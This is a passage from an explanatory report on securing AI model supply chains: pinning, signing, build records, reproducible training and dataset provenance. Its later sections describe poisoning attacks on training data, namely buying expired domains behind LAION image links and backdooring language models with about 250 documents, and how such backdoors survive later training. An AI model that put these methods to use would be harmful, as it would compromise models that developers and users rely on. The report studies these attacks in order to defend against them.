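The second part of the claim, that old models disappear, eventually comes true. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish retirement dates for their hosted models, and requests for a snapshot fail after its date. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In November of that year, it also committed to preserving the weights of those models for as long as the company exists, but this does not guarantee that customers can keep using them. Users can therefore rely on a dated snapshot only until the provider retires it.

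A snapshot fixes less than a commit hash does. Cesarano and Monperrus list several ways a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. An operator can store the weights at lower precision, change the routing rule that decides which version answers a request, or replace the software that runs the calculations, which can alter numerical results even with identical weights. Customers cannot directly check for any of these changes.

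Customers can test a hosted model for changes. If the appliance company used one, it could send the same few hundred questions about kettles and ovens every week and compare the scores, allowing for some random variation between runs. When the provider announces that it will retire the model, the company could use the same questions to choose a replacement and adjust its prompts before the deadline. A company that cannot accept a deadline set by somebody else should use a model whose weights it can download.

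### Pinning also holds back fixes

The main argument against pinning is that it blocks good changes along with bad ones. If a publisher fixes a security flaw in a model's custom code, users who load the model by name get the fix at the next download, while users who pinned the flawed version keep running it.

Pinning a model version can keep a program on a less safe file format. Developers traditionally saved PyTorch weights with pickle, a Python format that Hugging Face describes as insecure. Transformers now loads a safer format, safetensors, whenever the repository contains it. If the appliance company had pinned a commit from before the publisher added the safetensors file, its program could keep loading the pickle file for years.

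Projects are likely to accumulate outdated model pins, judging by how developers handle updates in ordinary software. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite several studies in which developers put off library updates because of the extra work, the frequency of new releases and the fear of breaking something. A team could easily pin a model version once and never update it.

However, loading by name is a poor way to get security fixes. It delivers every change the publisher makes, immediately and untested, and most changes have other purposes. In a sample of library changes examined by Banyongrakkul and colleagues, developers gave reasons for 60. Only three of those concerned security or policy, while 37 concerned compatibility. Developers explained only about one library change in seven, so the proportions among all changes could be different. Loading by name would also have delivered the altered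 files in the GGUF campaign described earlier.

The better policy is to pin and then update on purpose. For the appliance company, this could work as follows:

1. A scheduled program compares each pinned commit with the newest one in the publisher's repository and reports any difference.
2. An engineer reads the publisher's notes and the changes to any code. New weights can't be read in this way, so the engineer runs the chatbot's tests on them.
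3. If the results are good, the engineer replaces the old hash with the new one, writes down the reason and releases the chatbot with a new manifest.
4. The company keeps the old files in case it has to go back.

The third step takes some discipline. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a written mention of only 38% of model changes, compared with 67% of library changes. The procedure also depends on someone doing the first step regularly. For a serious flaw in custom code, the company should have a faster route with a short test, or switch the model off until the full tests are complete. A team that will never check for updates has a harder choice, but it should still pin models that run custom code, because an unpinned call lets whoever controls the repository run new code on the team's computers at any time.

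## What a signature or build record proves about a model

A commit hash gets the appliance company the same model files on every download. It doesn't show who made the files, how they made them or whether the model is safe to use. Someone who calls a model "verified" may mean any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
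| The file is unchanged | A hash from a source the user trusts | The file was harmful from the start |
| A known party approved it | A signature | The party made a mistake, lied or lost control of its account |
| The stated process made it | A signed build record or an independent rebuild | The process had bad inputs |
| It behaves safely | Tests of the model | The tests missed the inputs that cause harm |

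*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, with contributors from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends signing claims about all of these, including test scores. A signed claim about behaviour has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". A signature on a safety score of 95% shows that company A reported the score, which it can't easily deny later, but not that the score is right or that the test was any good. The coalition says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

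### Signing a model with Sigstore

A publisher who signs files in the traditional way has to guard a private key for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher. Sigstore, a free set of signing tools and services, ties each signature to an account login instead, so there is no long-lived key to steal. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a signature format for models, which often consist of many very large files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents a program that uses it. For the chatbot's base model, the process would work like this:

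1. The developer runs the program on the model's folder. It hashes every file, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account. An automated pipeline can use an identity of its own.
3. The program signs the manifest with the temporary key. It saves the manifest, signature and certificate together in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
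4. Sigstore adds the event to a public log, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove old ones.
5. The appliance company downloads the model and the signature file, and tells the program which account it expects. The program checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

In the fifth step, the company has to know which account should have signed the model. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed the copy under their own account, and the signature would have been valid.

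The log makes misuse visible but does not prevent it. If a thief signs a model with the developer's account, the log will contain an entry that the developer doesn't recognise. Sigstore therefore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A dishonest publisher could still sign two versions of a model and send one of them to a single target, but both signatures would be public, so the publisher would risk discovery. Google (2025) therefore slightly overstates the protection when it argues that the log makes it impossible to give different users different versions of a model.

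The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter the weights before publication, and verifying the signature just before the model is loaded. The signature also has to cover every file that affects behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and keep editing templates and other metadata afterwards. An attacker can change those unsigned files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack described in that paper.

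### Recording how an artifact was made

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. A common format for it, in-toto, has two main parts: the subject, which identifies the artifact by its hash, and the predicate, which contains the claim. OpenSSF's signed manifest is itself an in-toto statement with a very simple claim. SLSA, the framework introduced earlier, sets out what a statement must contain to serve as a build record. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists its fields as the builder, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of dependencies. For the chatbot's adapter, the main entries might look like this, again with invented hashes:

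| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Adapter file, 90b7 |
| Builder | The company's training service |
| Instructions | Training script at commit 5d2f |
| Parameters | Learning rate, number of steps, random seed |
| Dependencies | Base model 4c1e, support conversations b66a, container image 08e3 |

The training service should write this record itself while it runs the job. It lists what it loaded, adds a hash of the finished adapter and signs the record. Before deployment, another program checks the signature, confirms that the adapter matches the hash and compares the other entries with the values the company expects. If somebody trained the adapter on a different base model, the signature will still be valid but the comparison will fail.

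How much such a record is worth depends on how easily someone could forge it. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A build record exists, possibly unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates jobs from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

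SLSA calls a level 1 record "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, an engineer whose code runs inside a training job might still be able to reach the signing key and write a false record. At level 3, the engineer would have to find and exploit a weakness in the platform. According to SLSA, a build record in the Codecov case would have shown that the malicious file did not come from the expected build.

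The levels apply to one build at a time. The company's adapter could reach level 3 even if its base model had no build record. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* defends this choice because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all of their suppliers had. The rule is sensible, but it means that "SLSA level 3" describes only the last step in making a model.

### From valid provenance to a trustworthy model

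Google announced the first stable version of its model-signing library in April 2025. Its announcement claims that if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, and everyone signs and verifies at each stage, the approach "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The signature comes from the party it names and not from a thief.
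2. The build system did what its record states.
3. The data, code and base model that went into training were sound.
4. Someone compared the signature and record with their expectations before using the model.

From these it is supposed to follow that the model is trustworthy.

Short-lived certificates leave no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who gets into the publisher's account or pipeline can request a new certificate and publish a malicious release with a valid signature. The log helps only if the publisher is watching it, and users may download the release before the publisher notices.

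The second premise depends on whoever runs the build system. Even at level 3, the platform's operator can alter a job or its record. Insiders are a realistic concern. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's models. The SolarWinds attack showed that an outsider who gets into the build system can do the same kind of damage.

A build record, like a version manifest, can correctly list a poisoned dataset, so it is not evidence for the third premise. SLSA explicitly does not cover source code quality or producers who make malicious software on purpose.

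SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* states that SLSA protects consumers only when they check artifacts against expectations. Many consumers have no such expectations. A company that has never written down which builder, script and base model it accepts can confirm that a build record is genuine, but it has no basis for rejecting a genuine one.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a fifth, that sound inputs and an honest process produce a safe model. This premise is often false, as developers regularly discover behaviour that nobody intended or planted. The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that nobody tampered with the model between the choice of inputs and its use. This is still useful because inspecting a finished model is not enough to rule out planted behaviour (Google, 2023).

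### Why a second training run gives different weights

With ordinary software, outsiders can test the second premise by building the program again from the same source and comparing hashes. A mismatch is a reason to suspect tampering. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, report that this test works for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. A rebuild removes the need to trust one build system, but it can't expose bad source code, and it needs a builder that the same attacker hasn't compromised.

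Training rarely allows this check, mainly because computers round numbers. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears, which means the order of addition changes the answer. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip. When Badash and colleagues ran the same small multiplication on two NVIDIA GPUs, the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020.

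Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences build up. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes of differences between runs. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data. Many frameworks offer a "deterministic mode", but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

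An outsider who honestly repeats a training run will therefore almost certainly get a different hash, whether or not the original developer cheated. Comparing the two models' answers doesn't reliably reveal cheating either, because it could miss a backdoor.

The easiest response is to rely on a signed record of the training process instead of rebuilding the model. For most companies, this is the right place to start. But it requires trusting the build system again, so researchers have looked for stronger evidence.

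### Repeating the steps that can be exact

Some steps in making a model can give identical results when repeated, even though training does not. Quantization is the most useful example, because users of downloaded models often run a quantized copy while the original developer's signature covers only the full-precision weights. If a hobbyist made the copy and signed it, the signature shows who published it but not that it came from the signed original. A dishonest hobbyist could also sign a backdoored file. To check the copy's origin, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the hash of the result with that of the copy.

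Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could independently check the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weight files. None of the other 198 met their standard for an independent check, because none recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. The GGUF format has no field for this information, which makes the result less damning. For 148 of the repositories, an outsider could at least obtain the source weights and any calibration data.

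The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the popular 4-bit format they tested. They added two missing details: how the compiler had handled combined multiplication and addition, and, for some models, how the publisher had treated individual parts of the network. With these details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors.

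One compiler setting made all the tested platforms produce matching results. It increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.06%. Because the increase is so small, the developers of llama.cpp, the program that produces most such files, should make the setting the default. Until they do, the appliance company can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself.

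An exact match between a rebuilt quantized file and the published one does not show that the original weights are safe. Liu and Tsai point to an existing attack in which someone prepares full-precision weights that become harmful only after quantization. An honest rebuild from those weights would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

Because honest reruns differ slightly, an auditor could instead accept small differences. This may be enough to catch accidents, but it lets a deliberate attacker hide some changes. When Liu and Tsai tested this on quantized files, honest variation between build environments was large enough to hide small, evenly spread changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted change to the weights that represent words escaped their statistical test. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a stricter method, in which the trainer rounds intermediate results and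 stores the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Badash and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage.

### A training run that outsiders can replay

The more ambitious option is to remove the randomness from training. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with its data, code and a tool for replaying any step of its training. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs every calculation in a fixed order and draws random numbers the same way on every supported chip. They also kept the training data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. An auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a standard CPU and should get the same hash.

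The run processed 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) on 48 H100 GPUs and took 27.8 days of active training over 80,957 steps. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 24 minutes to replay one step and 3.7 years to replay them all. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

Replaying training steps at random is more likely to catch a cheating developer who changed more of them. If the developer added undeclared data to 1% of the steps, auditors who replayed 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one altered step, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the developer altered only one step, the auditors would need to replay 95% of the run for the same chance. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to install a backdoor, so full coverage matters more here than in an ordinary spot check.

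The method is also slow. Donaghy and colleagues report that it takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch, but this comparison leaves out the hashing after every step. With hashing, the run processed 169,000 tokens per second on six machines, against 1,136,000 for PyTorch, which makes it nearly seven times slower. To save time, the team trained with 8-bit numbers, which reduced the model's quality somewhat. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, although most of that gap may be because OLMo trained on ten times as many tokens.

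Open-1B shows that a complete, replayable pretraining run is possible at a small scale. Developers of the leading models, which are far larger, are unlikely to accept a fivefold increase in cost. The approach also requires publishing the data, which most companies refuse to do, and auditors have to rely on RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary.

Badash and colleagues instead leave the trainer's software unchanged. Their system, Hawkeye, imitates the arithmetic of particular NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, so an auditor who knows which GPU performed a calculation can repeat it exactly. It matched every result in tests on three generations of chips, including multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The method adds almost no overhead to training. However, the team reproduced only individual matrix multiplications, not a training run, which also involves other operations and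 communication between GPUs.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A developer who won't publish data or weights could train inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to its GPUs and the connections between them. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and an outsider can compare it with the measurement expected for that program. The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. The measurement covers the program but not the quality of the data it later reads.

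Speed may not be a serious obstacle on suitable hardware. *Atlas* (2025), a proposal for tracking a model's life cycle with signed records and secure hardware, cites tests in which protection slowed Llama 2 models by less than 10%. Those tests used protected areas of Intel processors, so they are weak evidence about training on thousands of GPUs. Older GPUs have no protected mode, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers full-scale training inside a protected processor often impractical in that case. It proposes keeping the model's state and the random numbers in the protected processor, sending the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU and rechecking a random sample of the results.

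Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify the result of a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. Proving every step of training is still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take 2.3 years to prove, even if its much larger network took no longer per step.

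Newer systems are faster because they prove less. The table compares Liang and colleagues' system with *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *ZKPROV* (2025):

| System | What it proves | Reported scale | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A fixed checkpoint gets a certain score on an auditor's test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |
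| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each step in training an adapter | Sequences of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| *ZKPROV* | A link between a fine-tuned model and a dataset | 8 billion parameters | Under 1.5 seconds for up to three datasets |

The method that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training is better understood as a way to make test results believable while the weights stay secret. It supports the claim about behaviour but not the claim about process, because it proves nothing about how the model was trained. The developer commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer cannot swap the weights later or tune them to the questions. A backdoored model would still pass if the questions did not include the trigger. The support for the claim about behaviour is also limited because the timings cover only the main operations, not a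 complete proof, and because the proof applies to a copy of the weights converted to integers, which may not be the copy that customers use.

Proofs for adapters are closer to practical use. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and an auditor could check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. That might suit a hospital or bank that has to account for how it adapted a model. ZKPROV's proofs are fast, but they don't cover the training calculations, so they provide weaker evidence that the dataset shaped the model as its developer describes.

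### Who signs and who checks

In 2023, researchers found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). Signing a commit is not quite the same as signing a model, but the figure shows how rare signing of any kind was. There seems to be no newer count for the whole registry, and more recent evidence is mixed.

NVIDIA has made the clearest progress. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using OpenSSF's format. On open registries, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that publishers rarely sign a complete release. OpenSSF has proposed that registries sign models automatically at upload and display a "signed" status. This would quickly increase the number of signed models, but it would also label the fake Privacy Filter "signed", so the label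 would have to show clearly whose signature it was.

Checking model signatures lags behind signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. Companies can automatically block unsigned container images from such clusters, but a model usually arrives as a separate download after those checks have finished. Kliukovkin found that checking signatures at this point "remains manual", even for NVIDIA's signed models. Red Hat distributes an add-on that verifies models before they start, but only those an administrator has marked for checking.

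Kliukovkin proposed that KServe itself refuse any model without the expected hash or an approved signature. In a benchmark, hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterward added up to 53%. The enforcement is only a design, which KServe's maintainers were still reviewing in July 2026.

Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, which hashes models and datasets on the GPU, to make checks fast enough to repeat every time a model loads. In their tests, it hashed models up to 269 times faster than a CPU and datasets up to 180 times faster. The figure of 269 is for SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. With the more common SHA-256, Sentry hashed models at most 30 times faster. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has about 1.6 billion parameters and took at most 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. Many companies could therefore manage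 without Sentry. The design also assumes that signers are honest and their keys are safe.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposed a gate that every artifact must pass before a company trains with it or deploys it. The gate checks signatures and build records, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons. In the paper's worked example, a downloaded checkpoint has no signature and uses a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it until somebody converts the file or supplies the missing evidence.

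Tan and colleagues report no results, but they plan to measure how many attacks the gate catches, how much it slows releases and how often it holds up harmless artifacts. How often it holds up harmless artifacts may determine whether anyone uses it. If most downloaded models have no signature, a strict gate will quarantine nearly everything, and engineers under pressure will start approving exceptions without reading them.

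The appliance company could start by signing its own release manifest after testing and configuring its servers to reject any file the manifest doesn't list. Neither step depends on its suppliers. For new models from outside, it could require a signature if the publisher offers one and a named employee's approval if not.

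## Recording where training data came from

The build record for the chatbot's adapter identifies the support conversations by a hash, b66a. An auditor can use that hash to check which file the company trained on, but not to find out who wrote the conversations, whether the company had permission to use them, or what an engineer removed beforehand. Those details belong in the data provenance, the record of where training data came from, on what terms, and what people and programs did to it before training.

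### Dataset, source or single record

A company can keep this record at three levels of detail:

| Level | Typical entry | Questions it can answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, version and hash of the whole dataset | Did we train on this dataset? | A few minutes per dataset |
| Source | Website, supplier or department, with the date, method and terms of collection | What did we take from this supplier, and may we use it? | Logging during collection, before the sources get mixed |
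| Record | Origin, date and hash of each document, image or conversation | Was this document in the training data? Which conversations came from this customer? | Software that preserves the link through every processing step |

Storage is a small part of the cost of recording where data came from, even when every item has its own entry. LAION-400M, for example, lists 408 million captioned images on the web. If each entry took 200 bytes for an address, a date and a hash, the whole record would need about 82 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

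Keeping texts linked to their sources is harder, because every tool that processes them has to pass the identifiers on. A program that removes duplicates may merge ten copies of a text from ten websites into one, and a filter may cut a page into paragraphs and keep three of them. *AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between detail and ease of adoption. The tool yProv captures each step in detail, but its users have to build it into their pipeline. The paper's own platform for scientific AI collects only what existing components already report.

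How much detail to record is unsettled. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, a summary of Google's guidance, lists the choice between recording dataset names and individual data points as a question that complicates data provenance. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum, roughly at the source level, for developers who train models from scratch. For each part of the training data, they should record the sources, collection method, licence and any restrictions. They should also record the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the resulting dataset versions, and any exceptions approved for a particular source.

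The appliance company should track the support conversations one by one, because they contain personal data and there are relatively few of them. For the manuals, recording the department and date is enough. For the downloaded base model, the company can record only what the developer disclosed, which may be a few dataset names or nothing.

### Origin, licence, processing history and quality

A provenance record can document some kinds of information fully and omit others, so it helps to distinguish four kinds. Origin covers who made the data and where the collector got them. The licence sets out what others may do with them. The processing history lists every change since collection. Quality describes whether the data are accurate and suitable for the purpose.

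A licence label can be wrong because of the data's origin. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Whoever attached that licence had no right to license the books. The origin of data can matter in court even when training on it is legal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court accepted the training as fair use, but not Anthropic's obtaining and storing of pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

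The processing history should include the settings of the collection software. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a new retry policy or routing rule can change what ends up in a dataset even when the sources and training code stay the same. For labelled data, the history should also include the version of the instructions the annotators followed.

Software can check for much of this documentation. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets. The tool's strictest setting requires a published licence, complete provenance and a score of at least 0.7 for how easily others can find and reuse the data, but a poisoned dataset could meet all three requirements.

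### Links that change after the check

Many image datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. The publisher of LAION-400M, for example, distributes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Website owners can change the pictures at any time while the list stays the same, so a developer who records only the name "LAION-400M" and the hash of the list has not recorded which pictures the model was trained on.

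*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could use this gap. When the owner of a web domain doesn't renew it, anybody can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The paper checked which domains in ten datasets had lapsed and what they would cost. For about $60 a year, someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images.

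New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M, which lists 747 million images, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that somebody could have bought for less than $1,000.

To test how much damage this could do, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. An attacker cannot change the captions, so they need images whose captions already suit the attack. The experiment allowed up to $1,000 for domains, so an attacker who spends $60 to control 40,800 images may not get the ones needed for a working attack.

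They also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain in the dataset they examined most closely belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### The hash check and its price

The defence is to publish a hash of every image along with its address. The downloading program hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. This stops the attack for images that were harmless when the publisher hashed them. The publisher should compute each hash when collecting the image, because a domain may change hands before the dataset is released.

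The price is that the check also rejects harmless changes. Websites resize, crop and recompress pictures all the time, and each of these operations produces a different hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept an original download from 2018 of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, and compared it with a new download in 2023:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
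| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

A strict check would have thrown away 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, presumably almost all of them harmless. Checking a perceptual hash instead, which stays nearly the same when a picture is resized, would keep most of them. But an attacker can design a harmful picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so this check offers little protection against deliberate poisoning.

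Only some dataset publishers provide hashes. Two of the ten datasets in the study already came with them, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool used for about three quarters of the downloads they observed, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes when the researchers revised the paper.

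A simpler option, for a developer with enough storage and the right to keep the images, is to download them once and train only from that copy. This protects against later changes and loses nothing to resizing, but it doesn't help if somebody replaced a picture before the download.

### 250 documents among hundreds of millions

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the amount an attacker would have to control would become impractically large.

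The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

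Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

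The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, a share more than 20 times as large, but the results were much the same. At least up to 13 billion parameters, the result depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

The researchers chose gibberish, which is among the less worrying things a backdoor could produce, because they could measure it during training. They found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a model that switched from English to German, and with chat models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

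The study left open whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Two later papers give a mixed picture:

- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, or about 90 of 4,500, was enough for a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A subsequent round of clean training on people's preferences deactivated it.
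- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted behaviour through all the usual stages in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In one test of the largest model, the backdoor worked in 1.1% of attempts after the first stage, 16.2% after fine-tuning and 12.5% at the end. Results varied widely between runs. On a standard set of clean prompts, the planted behaviour never appeared.

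The second paper used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, roughly 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. It is evidence that a backdoor can partly survive later training, but not that 250 documents are enough to create one that does. Developers can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor, although nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages can make a finished commercial assistant do something seriously harmful.

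### Finding the harmful documents

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. A list of sources does not improve those odds much, because the poisoned pages can be on ordinary websites on the list.

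The record becomes useful once somebody has a clue to start from. Suppose a user discovers that a certain phrase makes the chatbot produce nonsense. The base model's developer can search the training text for documents containing that phrase and look up their origin. If they all come from one website, the developer can find everything else from that site, including any pages with a different trigger that no user has found yet, and then list the checkpoints trained on those pages. If the record gave only the dataset's name, such as "a web crawl from March", the developer couldn't use it to trace the documents to a particular website.

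Souly and colleagues note that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, while the defender can inspect the dataset and the finished model afterwards. The developer has this advantage only if it still has the exact data. If it keeps both the data and record-level provenance, it can apply new detection methods to a model it has already trained.

### Missing and wrong licence labels

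Researchers have measured licences better than any other part of data provenance. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, traces popular datasets back to their original papers, code repositories and websites. The group's first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning. The three main hosting sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The group reduced this to about 31% by searching for each licence by hand.

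Hugging Face's licence label matched the group's own finding for only 35% of the datasets. In about three quarters of the mismatches, Hugging Face had no label for a dataset whose licence the group could find. Labels that are too permissive are more dangerous than missing ones. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as free for commercial use, but the group found non-commercial or academic-only terms for 122 of them (26%). Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistake the licence for a project's code for the licence of its data.

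Even the 26% depends on the group's decision to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. They are a contract with OpenAI's customers, and it is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer made.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024; revised February 2025), the Initiative's larger audit, compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of the websites or models that supplied their content. Only about a quarter of the datasets had non-commercial licences, yet in each of the three media, more than 80% of the content came from sources with restrictions that the datasets did not document. For over 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with the source's terms. A developer who checks only the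 dataset's licence will miss these restrictions, even if that licence is recorded correctly.

The same problem occurs further along the chain. Jewitt and colleagues more recently traced 232,270 paths from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. One of their examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model of the kind the appliance company uses for its search index. It has a permissive licence, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms.

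Lawyers disagree about whether a model is legally derived from its training data, so not every such case is a violation. Of the cases where a model with a clear licence was trained on a dataset without one, 89.5% involved the tenth of unlicensed datasets used by the most such models. These datasets include ImageNet-1K, The Pile and BookCorpus. Clear statements from a few dozen publishers would settle a large share of the doubtful cases, so the problem may be easier to fix than the totals suggest.

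### Standards for dataset records

There is no shortage of formats for recording all this. They differ mainly in whether people or programs are meant to read them.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed Datasheets for Datasets, a questionnaire about a dataset's purpose, creation, contents and suitable uses. Datasheets are good for explaining a single dataset to a person, but Mahari and colleagues consider them too laborious for a model trained on hundreds of datasets and observed that fewer developers were writing them. Their alternative is an automatically generated Data Provenance Card, which lists each dataset's creators, sources and licence, like a bibliography.

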